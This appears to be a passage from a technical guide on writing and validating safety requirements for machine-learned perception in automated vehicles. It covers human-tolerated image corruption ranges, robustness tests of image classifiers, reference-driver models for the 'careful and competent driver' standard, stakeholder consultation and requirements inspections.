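In the example, a classifier that was wrong two times out of three still passed the first requirement. Both requirements only limit how much the component's performance can drop, so they need to be combined with an absolute requirement, such as SR1's 95 per cent of frames.

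### Finding where people start to fail

Hu and colleagues measured the two limits with about 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose between "car" and "not car". The short exposure was meant to make the comparison with a machine fair, and a noise pattern between images reduced the influence of one image on the next. Qualification tests and sanity checks removed spammers and people who had misunderstood the task, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

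The main experiment used images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of the eight transformations, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. This gave 40,000 judgements of altered images and 40,000 of originals. The researchers repeated the experiment for four transformations on CIFAR-10, a collection of very low-resolution pictures.

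To estimate the limits, the researchers sorted the pairs by visual-change score into equal intervals, smoothed the results, and used a one-sided statistical test to find the point at which people began to do worse than on the originals. The range up to that point is the human-tolerated range. For prediction-preservation, the baseline was the 5 per cent of pairs with the smallest changes.

| Transformation | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, prediction | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, prediction |
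|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |

These values are from the published table. For brightness on ImageNet, the table gives 0.87 for both, but the paper's text gives 0.80 and 0.86.

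For frost scores up to 0.84, a component must be as accurate as it is on clear images, and for scores up to 0.91, its labels must be as steady as they are under minimal frost. These limits are high because people could still tell whether there was a car at 0.84, where only 16 per cent of the visual information remains by the VIF measure.

The score is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because people start to fail at different values for different transformations. The ImageNet limits for correctness run from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for blur, so a limit for one kind of change can't be applied to an unrelated one. The limits also differ between sets of images. People tolerated JPEG compression up to 0.94 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. Hu and colleagues say that the data are reusable only for images with the same characteristics, such as road scenes from one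 region taken with similar cameras. They checked reuse within ImageNet by re-estimating the human performance curves from two random subsets, each with 60 per cent of the images, and found no significant difference. This is a mild test, because each subset is part of the full set it was compared with.

The contrast figures look odd. On ImageNet, people started changing their answers at 0.28 but stayed as accurate as before up to 0.77, while on CIFAR-10 their accuracy fell before their answers started to change. This is possibly because the baseline for prediction is only about 50 pairs (5 per cent of 1,000).

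The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. The method tests for a statistically significant drop in accuracy, and a small experiment can detect only a large drop. If people are right 95 per cent of the time on clean images and an interval contains 250 answers, accuracy has to fall by about two and a half percentage points before the test detects it. With ten times as many answers, a fall of less than one point is enough. A bigger experiment would therefore tend to give a lower human limit, and so an easier requirement for the component. A team should decide beforehand how large a drop in human performance matters, and then recruit enough people to detect it.

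It is also uncertain how to apply the test, because Hu and colleagues describe the limit as the point where performance drops significantly, but their detailed procedure returns the first interval where the probability of a drop is at least 0.05. Read literally, the procedure finds where a drop is merely possible. Anyone repeating the method should first check which limit the published code uses.

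### Checking ResNet50

To check a component, the team generates altered images within the human-tolerated range and calculates what Hu and colleagues call the reliability distance. For correctness, this is accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the altered images, so a positive distance means that the component got worse. Because the test images are only a sample, the team adds a margin for chance, and the component passes with 95 per cent confidence if

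$$\Delta\hat{m} + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0$$

where Δm̂ is the measured distance and *σ* its standard deviation.

For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, with 200 batches of 50 images, the distance was 0.0045 and the standard deviation 0.0061. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to the distance gives 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145. This is above zero, so the test does not show that ResNet50 meets the requirement. For prediction-preservation, the sum is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085, which is also above zero, so the test does not show that ResNet50 meets that requirement either.

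This is a weaker finding than showing that ResNet50 violates the requirement, because a drop of 0.0045 is smaller than the standard deviation and could be chance. Under the rule, developers must show that the component meets the requirement, and it does not pass if the evidence is unclear. This is the right default for safety. The estimate of the human limits uses the opposite default, since people count as unaffected until somebody demonstrates a drop.

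With no tolerance for any loss, however, the burden becomes almost impossible to meet. Consider a component that is exactly as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. Its measured distance will scatter around zero, and to pass it has to come out at least 1.645 standard deviations below zero, which happens about once in 20 attempts. ResNet50 was right on 99.53 per cent of the clean images. Had it been right on every noisy image, its distance would have been −0.0047, and with the same standard deviation the sum would still be above zero. (A perfect score would itself reduce the standard deviation, but probably not by enough.)

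The usual remedy is to state how much loss is acceptable. If the requirement allowed a drop of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would pass on the same data. A risk budget like the one Pai derives for the runway signs can supply this limit. The human experiment cannot, because it measures how far conditions may deteriorate and does not measure how often the component may fail.

### Thirteen models and their rankings

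Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, seven trained on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. None met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. These were leading models for their time, and the result is little guide to how a component built today would perform. It is also partly due to the strictness of the test, since several ImageNet models had slightly negative distances for prediction-preservation and still did not pass. But some of the failures were real. Under changes in contrast that people tolerate, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model called RLAT fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent, which is more than any reasonable margin would allow.

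The researchers also compared their rankings with those of the standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which apply each transformation at five preset strengths. For JPEG compression, RLAT ranked first of seven on the benchmark. The paper's results table shows it fifth on correctness-preservation and first on prediction-preservation, although the text puts it at the bottom by the new method. Another model, RLATAugMixNoJSD, ranked second on the benchmark, second on correctness-preservation and last on prediction-preservation. It was usually right about the compressed images but changed its answer on about 6 per cent of them, which a benchmark that measures only accuracy cannot detect.

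Some of the other differences are probably due to chance. Under Gaussian noise, the best ImageNet model on the benchmark came fifth of six on prediction-preservation, but all six distances lay between −0.0002 and 0.0011, well within ResNet50's standard deviation of 0.0045. Ranking by distance can also favour the worse model. For brightness on ImageNet, the model ranked first for correctness was less accurate than the second on both the original and the altered images, and ranked higher only because its accuracy fell slightly less. Distances are useful for finding a weakness in one component, but a team choosing between components should look at accuracy on the altered images.

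### Newer networks and more people

Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment, reported in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). It used 14 kinds of image damage, and its 7,718 participants chose among 16 categories. The researchers also tested 21 networks, including vision transformers (a newer type of network than ResNet50) and DINOv2, which led the ImageNet-C rankings at the time.

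They dropped the cut-off and compared people with networks over the whole scale from 0 to 1. For each they drew a curve of accuracy against the visual-change score. Their main index is

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h>m}}{A^{h}}$$

where *A<sup>h</sup>* is the area under the human curve and *A<sup>h>m</sup>* is the area by which the human curve lies above the model's. An index of 1 means that the network does at least as well as the average person at every level of damage.

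No network reached 1 for accuracy under Gaussian noise, though three did for consistency. The same three were more accurate than people at scores above 0.85, where the noise hides most of what a person needs. The largest remaining gap was for blur. The newest of these networks date from around 2023, so these figures are also out of date, but the pattern still matters for writing requirements because a single average would hide it. A network can be more accurate than people on badly damaged images but less accurate on moderately damaged ones.

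The preset strengths of ImageNet-C left large gaps in the scale, covering only a third of it for motion blur. Shen and colleagues retrained two older networks on about 12,000 images that covered more of the scale. Both networks improved, as the group had suggested in 2022 they might, but stayed well short of human performance. Under frost, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50, averaged over the whole scale, rose from 0.43 to 0.58.

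The human curves show that people got worse slowly at first and then, after a turning point, quickly. A large enough experiment would therefore detect a small loss well inside the human-tolerated range. The turning point also seems to depend on the task. With 16 categories, people's accuracy began to fall at a score of about 0.8 under uniform noise, a speckle that affects people much as Gaussian noise does. In the earlier car experiment, the limit for Gaussian noise was 0.91. The two studies estimated these points differently, but it makes sense that naming an object takes a clearer picture than saying whether it is a car.

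Shen and colleagues also found that four kinds of noise affected people in the same way, as did five kinds of blur, so a team can test people on one kind of noise and one kind of blur and reuse the results for the others. To find out whether two kinds of damage are interchangeable, the researchers ask people whether they can tell them apart, which takes about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for a full experiment. The component still needs to be tested on each kind, because the networks reacted differently to Gaussian and uniform noise when there was a lot of it.

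### From classification to detection

A car needs to know where a pedestrian is as well as whether there is one. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extend the method to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and then naming it. For precision, the parts multiply:

$$\text{Precision}_{\text{detection}} = \text{Precision}_{\text{location}} \times \text{Precision}_{\text{class, given location}}$$

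People do the two tasks separately, each with its own time limit, and each task has its own requirement. A component that meets both requirements also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, though a component may fail one and still be acceptable overall. The published *Human Experiment* data cover two transformations, frost and brightness.

Scoring location and classification separately can show a developer what to fix. Two detectors had the same average precision for finding people, 0.39. On a scale where 1 means the requirement is fully met, the first scored 0.77 for location and 0.84 for classification, and the second scored 0.81 for location and 0.73 for classification. In a car whose radar already gives the position, the first would probably be the better choice.

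Precision is a seriously incomplete safety measure because it does not fall when a detector misses a pedestrian. Missed objects appear to be the usual way detectors fail. In *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark that alters the objects in an image, shrinking them raised the number of missed detections per image by 106 per cent on average, while false detections stayed fairly stable. A detector that stops reporting pedestrians in frost could meet a requirement to preserve precision, so a team also needs a matching requirement on recall. The visual-change score cannot measure changes of geometry such as shrinking. For size, a team would have to measure human limits directly, for instance by the height of the pedestrian in the image.

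The required range of conditions is harder to set for sensors other than cameras. People do not see radar returns, for example, so there is no natural human limit to measure. The hazard analysis is still fairly easy to adapt, and *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (2022) discusses using a HAZOP for non-camera sensors.

### Where people are the wrong yardstick

The participants saw each still picture for a fifth of a second, on unknown screens, whereas a driver approaching a junction watches the scene for several seconds as it gets larger. The participants probably performed worse than drivers would, so the limits are likely to be too lenient for a component that replaces a driver. The simplicity of the task has the opposite effect, because telling a car from other objects is easier than reading a speed limit. The data do not show which effect is larger. For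 a real system, the team would have to repeat the experiment with its own camera and task, and preferably with short video clips.

Hu and colleagues draw the settings of each transformation uniformly, though they acknowledge that heavy snow matters less for a car in the tropics. Their check pools all the altered images up to the limit, so a detector that loses a little accuracy everywhere can get the same distance as one that works well until just below the limit and then collapses. The second detector is far more dangerous on a frosty morning. Reporting the result for each interval of the score, as they already do for the human experiment, would distinguish the two. The method also tests one transformation at a time, whereas frost, darkness and blur can occur together on a winter evening.

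A more basic difficulty is that people are unsafe in some of the conditions a car will meet, and the method sets no requirements beyond the human-tolerated range. If people stop recognising pedestrians at a certain density of fog, a car that also stops recognising them at that density meets the requirement, even if it is still moving at 70 km/h. Deciding how fast a car should drive in such fog requires a standard for how a careful driver behaves, which tests of human eyesight don't provide.

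Matching human sight also makes less sense when the component backs up a person. In Pai's example, the pilot is already looking for the "no entry" signs, and the warning system adds a second layer of protection. If the system works only where a pilot could see the sign, it helps a distracted pilot but not one whose view is blocked by fog. Designers may want a range that starts where human vision fails, and they will have to derive that range from the hazard.

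For a component that takes over a person's task, human perception gives a more defensible minimum than a list of fog levels that nobody has measured. A frost clause to replace part of MLR2 would specify the camera, the task and the frost limit measured for them. It would also state how many percentage points of recall the detector may lose up to that limit, at the car's confidence threshold. Heavier frost would need a separate requirement for how the car recognises it and how much it slows down.

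## Using the conduct of a careful human as the standard

The human-tolerated range sets how well a car must see, but not how fast it should drive or when it should brake. For such conduct, regulators have mostly settled on the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The phrase is easy to agree on, but engineers can't test a car against it until someone decides how this driver behaves.

### Where the phrase stands in law

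*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its own speed on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. The regulation has fixed rules for some situations, such as stopping behind a stationary vehicle. In conditions those rules don't cover, the system must limit risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide them in authorising vehicles. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft, the Statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer than they would be without them. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to such drivers, although the Act would allow a higher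 one. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final Statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. They include draft UN Regulation No. 185, which requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver "as a general concept". The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

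Officials are still writing the guidance on how to apply the concept. A draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, without presuming that any one approach is better. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a UK proposal that names two approaches, one based on a reference driver and one on behaviours. A vote on the guidance could come in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the draft is adopted, two manufacturers could satisfy the same clause using different definitions of a careful driver, and an assessor would have to examine the definition as well as the car.

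### A cut-in, step by step

A reference driver is a small computer model of a person driving in an emergency. Engineers put the model and the automated system through the same simulated situation. If the model avoids the crash, the crash counts as preventable and the system should avoid it too. Regulation 157 includes two such models as guidance.

The first model driver responds to a cut-in by braking and never steers. A car in the next lane normally wanders up to 0.375 metres either side of the lane's centre. When it goes further, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is below two seconds.

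Suppose the automated car is doing 108 km/h (30 metres per second) and a car doing 72 km/h (20 metres per second) moves into its lane. The gap closes at 10 metres per second until the automated car starts braking.

| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.02 s | 3.9 m |
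| Total | 2.77 s | 21.0 m |

This is an ordinary stopping-distance calculation using the difference between the two speeds. If the gap is at least 21 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone, the crash is preventable. More than half of the 21 metres is used up during the driver's reaction time, so a model driver who took half a second longer would need 26 metres, and crashes with a starting gap between 21 and 26 metres would no longer count as preventable. The regulation gives no source for its reaction times, but a document from the Japanese car industry gives some of the background.

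A cut-in by a car that holds a steady, lower speed also falls under one of the fixed rules. If the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, and *v<sub>rel</sub>* is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. In the example it gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

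The rule and the model driver set different standards for which crashes must be avoided. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide, in a lane of 3.5 metres, moves sideways at one metre per second. Its wheel reaches the reference point about 0.8 seconds after it leaves the wandering zone, and by then a gap of 21 metres has shrunk to 13. The rule therefore requires some crashes to be avoided that the model driver could not avoid. If the car moves sideways at half that speed, the model driver starts braking before the wheel reaches the reference point, and is the stricter standard.

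### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, compares its system with a model called NIEON, a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the response time varies with the situation:

$$\text{response time} = a + b \times \text{ramp-up time}$$

The ramp-up time is how long the conflict takes to become apparent. Researchers fitted the line to data from human drivers who were looking at the road when the conflict arose. These drivers responded faster when the conflict developed faster.

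With invented values of 0.5 seconds for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, a driver responds after 0.7 seconds to a swerve that develops in 0.4 seconds, and after 1.3 seconds to a drift that takes 1.6 seconds. If the driver brakes like the UN model in the cut-in above, the swerve requires a gap of 16.5 metres and the drift 22.5 metres. The UN model's driver takes 1.15 seconds to respond in either case.

Waymo sets the strictness of the test by changing *a*, which is roughly like choosing a faster or slower percentile of the human population. It bases the choice on the level of risk it considers acceptable. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so the system has to beat a quicker driver. In the cut-in, each tenth of a second of response time moves the line by a metre. The response time therefore reflects both measurements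 of people and a policy decision, so an assessor should ask for the fitted value as well as the adjusted one.

Waymo also has an interest in where the standard is set. Four of its employees worked on *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), which describes a later model, and patent applications may cover the techniques in it. These interests are a good reason for outsiders to test the models, though they don't make the models wrong.

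### Testing the model drivers against real ones

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) independently compared the two UN models, which exist in open-source versions, with people in real cut-ins. The data came from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in six regions of the United States. The researchers used 38 near-crashes in which a slower car moved abruptly into the driver's lane and the driver braked in time. They left out drivers who steered away, because the models only brake, and events involving distraction.

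They reconstructed each event from the video and removed the driver's braking, so the car continued at a constant speed. Then they had each model control the car and recorded when it braked and whether it crashed. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

The second UN model, the fuzzy safety model, predicts the paths of both cars and rates the danger from 0 to 1. It brakes gently for a possible conflict and harder, at up to 6 metres per second squared, when a crash is imminent.

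| | Human drivers | First UN model | Second UN model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Events in which it braked later than the human | | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Events in which it did not brake | | 4 | 0 |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model crashed in three of the 24 events where braking was necessary. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly. People respond sooner to a sudden swerve, but this model's fixed 1.15-second reaction time starts only when the car leaves the wandering zone. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model is not a competent and careful driver in such situations, and that a system approved against it could be dangerous in traffic.

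They consider the second model too careful. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Such caution can make the test unfair. If the model slows down at a slight drift that any sensible driver would ignore, it may avoid a crash when the other car later swerves, and the crash then counts as preventable even though no human could have avoided it.

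The evidence against the first model is stronger. The sample included only people who had avoided a crash, which favours the human drivers, but the effect is probably small because only three of the researchers' initial 685 events were crashes. The volunteers were also not selected for skill, so a model that brakes later than these ordinary, attentive drivers can hardly represent careful ones.

The case against the second model is less certain. Drivers who see a cut-in coming and ease off early seldom have a near-crash, so the sample leaves out some of the most careful driving. The comparison also measures when braking starts but not how hard the braking is, and a driving instructor may well recommend braking lightly two seconds early. However, an earlier study of everyday motorway traffic found that the model often braked for cars that never left their lane.

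Olleja and colleagues want substantial improvements to both models, including a measure of urgency such as the other car's sideways speed, and validation on crashes as well as near-crashes. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that an EU project, BERTHA, has since built models that represent the diversity of human driving. Such models should make simulated traffic more realistic, but they can't set the benchmark, because somebody still has to choose which of the many drivers counts as careful.

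### Examining the car like a learner driver

A reference driver applies only once a conflict has begun, but much of careful driving consists of avoiding conflicts, for instance by slowing down near a school. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulation tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and proposes a framework that also covers good driving in general.

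The UK government has based its draft on behaviours. The draft's ten principles include keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and adapting to the road and weather. Britain's driving-test agency has helped to turn its examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition can be checked, and it sets a much higher standard than the ordinary driving test.

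Behaviours also need figures. The draft's principle on weather uses the vague phrase "safe margins". A team can take a limit from Britain's Highway Code, under which drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Suppose a car in fog can detect pedestrians at only 40 metres, and reacts and brakes like the first UN model. It needs 53 metres to stop from 70 km/h. To stop within 40 metres, it must travel at no more than about 58 km/h, and slower on a wet road, because the model assumes full grip.

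### Average, careful or best achievable

In 2022 the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales put forward three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and some thought all three standards were too low. When the government at the time proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

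In the cut-in, the gap needed to avoid a collision depends on whose conduct is the standard. The careful driver of the UN model needs 21 metres, and a driver who first looks at a phone for two seconds needs 41. An automated system with the same brakes that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 12.5.

The average for human drivers includes drunk and tired drivers as well as careful ones. A system that only has to beat this average may crash in situations that any attentive person would handle, as long as it makes up for this elsewhere. For example, it could be worse than people at avoiding cyclists if it prevented enough rear-end collisions. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide such differences. One operator already appears to have exceeded the average. The UK government cites research by Waymo that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury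 crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, although those miles were driven in the United States.

A careful driver is a better standard because it applies to each situation separately. It permits any crash that a careful human could not have avoided, even if the car's own sensors and brakes could have. In the example, those are the crashes between 12.5 and 21 metres.

A standard of the best achievable would not excuse them. Those who want more than "careful and competent" argue that this standard wastes the technology's abilities and may reduce public support for it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants acceptance criteria set above the level of safety found in recent accident data for the same kind of service and area. The UK government replies that nobody has defined or measured a standard higher than careful and competent, and that adding one to the international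 rules would delay vehicles that could already save lives. This argument has some merit. The best achievable also changes with every new sensor, so a car could meet the standard one year and fail it the next without having changed.

But the delay argument holds only if a higher standard must be a single fixed bar for every car, and Regulation 157 already contains an alternative. Its general requirements oblige a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, and under its annex some systems are expected to prevent crashes that humans could not. A team can write its objective the same way, making the careful driver the minimum and requiring the car to use any further ability it has. This duty would be hard to enforce before approval, but after a crash investigators could ask whether the car had met it.

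The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. No self-driving fleet operates at scale in Britain, so the data to test such a target don't exist yet, and collision statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. These are sound reasons not to rely on outcomes at the start, but outcomes still need to be checked later, because the government's belief that careful behaviour will produce safer roads is a prediction. The Act requires ministers to report on the fleet's performance every year.

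### Asking the people affected

In six workshops commissioned by the UK government, members of the public gave moderate support to the careful driver as a standard, and more when they understood it to mean better than average. They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and described careful driving as a set of behaviours rather than a rate of accidents. Such consultation helps most where no licence or examiner defines competent conduct, as with many systems used in hospitals.

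The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* uses the example of an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. An infusion pump delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's vein, and an autonomous one would adjust the treatment itself. Designers first find out what clinicians need by interviewing them or having them work through simulated care. They turn the findings into requirements, build a prototype and take it back to stakeholders. The stakeholders' feedback indicates how far the design meets the requirements and whether those were the right ones.

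Some of the resulting requirements concern training. Clinicians must keep up their core skills so that they can take over when the pump fails, and must learn enough about AI to recognise its limitations and avoid relying on it too much. Others concern the pump's design. Clinicians should be able to override it manually, and its alerts should show what it is doing without overwhelming them. The hospital should introduce the pump gradually, starting in low-risk areas, so that clinicians can come to trust it.

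An engineer who considered only the hazard of a wrong dose might have missed most of these requirements. But they are not yet testable. "The system shall avoid alert fatigue" needs a limit, and that limit has to allow for the danger of a missed alert. A team might require that nurses in a simulated shift notice a wrong infusion rate within two minutes in 95 per cent of trials, with no more than one false alert an hour. These figures are invented, and the team would have to justify its own, for example by how quickly the drug can do harm. It could then simulate a pump that only just meets its limits and ask the nurses whether they could work with it.

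According to York's guidance, consultation is not "a standalone approach", and the example suggests why. All six of its requirements concern clinicians. The patient, who bears most of the risk, may be sedated and unable to take part, so the team would need to ask former patients and relatives about matters such as pain. The requirements also don't limit the error in the dose, so that limit has to come from pharmacology and a hazard analysis.

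People find it hard to describe a danger they have never encountered. A nurse knows how today's pumps fail, but has probably never seen a learned component give a confident wrong answer for an unusual patient. People may also behave differently from what they say in an interview. A clinician may sincerely promise to check every change the pump makes, then stop checking after three months without an error. A simulation can show more than an interview, but an afternoon with a prototype can't show how skills fade over a year.

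If the same clinicians give the interviews and test the prototype, they are also likely to approve a design that contains their own omissions. A team can reduce this risk by testing with clinicians from another hospital who took no part in the interviews, and by including the night shift, when fewer colleagues are around to notice a mistake.

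## Organising a peer review of the objective

People who write an objective know what they meant, so they tend to miss its gaps. Other colleagues can find some of those gaps before anyone trains or accepts a model. Engineers usually organise this as an inspection, a formal review in which several readers study a document alone and then compare their findings in a meeting.

The method comes from IBM, where Michael Fagan described it in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. He used it on code and on program designs, some of them written in English prose. In one insurer's program, inspections caught 82 per cent of all the errors found up to six months into its use. About half of the errors they caught were logic errors, and most of those were omissions from the design rather than mistakes in it. This is encouraging for reviewing objectives, where omissions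 are hard to spot.

The SMIRK team inspected two documents: the requirements specification and the data specification, which sets the requirements for the training and test images.

### The six steps

Borg and colleagues divide the work into planning, overview, preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up. In planning, the people who wrote the document prepare it for review, invite reviewers and decide what else the reviewers should see. *Experience with Fagan's Inspection Method* (Doolan, 1992) describes a group at Shell that inspected 11 requirements specifications for its seismic software. Serious disagreements about a project's scope often came up in the meetings, because nobody had inspected the three-page document that defined it. The panels increasingly wanted to inspect that document first. For a learned component, the equivalent document is the safety requirement from stage 1 of AMLAS.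 A panel that reads MLR1 without SR1 can't notice that an average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee a detection rate of 95 per cent.

Fagan also had teams inspect test plans and test cases, which the two SMIRK inspections did not cover. A reader who compared SMIRK's pass criteria with its requirements could have noticed that the limit on repeated misses changed from 1 to 3 per cent.

The SMIRK team held its inspections once it had a working first version and stable requirements. Waiting that long does little harm when a simulator produces the images, as it did for SMIRK. A team that pays people to label photographs should inspect the definitions before the labelling starts. The inspections at Shell took about 2.2 person-hours per page, including preparation and administration, so a 20-page specification would take about 44. Doolan calculates that each hour of inspection saved nearly 30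 hours of later repairs. This figure depends on rough assumptions, for example that every 25 minor defects would have led to one fault report from users.

At SMIRK's overview meeting, the lead authors explained the structure of the document, introduced a checklist and gave each reviewer a perspective to read from, based on the reviewer's expertise. They emailed the same information to those who missed the meeting. When presenting the document, authors should explain its structure but not what its requirements mean, because reviewers who have been given one reading of a requirement are less likely to notice another.

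Every reviewer first read the document alone and noted questions, issues and possible improvements. The reviewers met two weeks after they started preparing. Shell's inspectors read five to six pages an hour, so most of those two weeks was probably meant to leave time for other work.

At the online meeting, the SMIRK team went through the entire document, compared the individual findings and recorded every issue in a protocol. Fagan sets stricter rules. He limits a session to two hours, because people find fewer errors after that. A trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs it. One participant, usually the programmer who will write the code, paraphrases each part of the design and explains how to implement it, while the others look for errors. They record errors without discussing fixes, unless the solution is obvious. For a learned component, the person who will instruct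 the annotators could paraphrase the text, since the annotators' labels will follow that person's understanding of it.

Borg and colleagues mention no outside moderator. Some current projects use one only when needed. In Eclipse S-CORE's *Baselibs Requirements Inspection Checklist*, a draft for safety-related automotive software, for example, a moderator steps in only to settle a conflict between the author and reviewers.

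During rework, SMIRK's lead authors revised the specification and kept each change traceable in the project's version history. In the follow-up, the reviewers who had raised an issue checked that the authors had resolved it. Fagan gives this check to the moderator and requires a full reinspection if more than 5 per cent of the material has changed. He also insists that managers never use the results to appraise the author, since people who expect to be marked down for errors have a reason to hide them.

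New requirements, such as the two on robustness that came out of SMIRK's inspection, need a second round of individual reading because nobody has yet reviewed them independently. Borg and colleagues describe the procedure clearly but don't report how many reviewers took part or how many issues they found, so a reader can't judge how thorough the inspections were.

### Choosing the readers

All of SMIRK's reviewers worked in automotive research and development and represented the organisations that built the system and wrote the paper. They knew the subject well, but they probably shared many assumptions about it, and they had an interest in the project's success. This is tolerable for a demonstrator that runs only in a simulator, but a carmaker should want at least one reviewer with no stake in whether the project finishes on time.

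Some evidence supports including people from outside software. *Investigation of individual factors impacting the effectiveness of requirements inspections* describes an experiment repeated with developers at three companies in Turkey. As in the original experiment, inspectors with a degree related to software engineering were less effective at inspecting requirements than those with other degrees. The researchers could not assign degrees at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain the result. Shell's panels included geophysicists and people who used the software full time. According to Doolan, one or two experienced users on a panel always found some major defects in the user interface.

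Different readers would probably object to different parts of the earlier hypothetical requirement that a detector must find 99 per cent of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight.

| Reader | What this reader might notice | What this reader might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | At 70 km/h, the car needs more than 40 metres to stop | How annotators will apply the definition |
| Model developer | "Find" has no confidence threshold or minimum overlap | People who never appear in the data |
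| Domain expert, such as a crash investigator | "Daylight" leaves dusk unclear | What a camera cannot capture |
| Affected user, such as a wheelchair user | The definition of a pedestrian leaves out wheelchair users | Errors in the metric |
| Outsider with no stake in the project | It is unclear whether the 99 per cent refers to people or to images | Anything that takes technical knowledge |

Fagan considers four people a good team size, and Shell used four to six, so one panel can include most of these readers. Affected users may need more help with the document than the others. Someone other than the author should give this help, for the same reason that the author should not explain the requirements at the overview.

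### Checklists and perspectives

Readers can all answer the same checklist questions, such as whether the document defines all its interfaces, or each reader can have a separate task. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, compared the two approaches, first with 48 graduate students and then with 18 professional developers. Teams of three inspected specifications for a water-level monitor, which had 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, which had 26. The researchers had planted none of the faults in either specification.

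Some teams had only a general list of fault types, others had a detailed checklist, and in the rest each reader followed a step-by-step procedure, called a scenario, for finding particular kinds of fault. The scenario teams found more faults than either of the others, among both students and professionals. The checklist teams did no better than those with the general list. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports that the improvement with scenarios was about 35 per cent in the student experiment.

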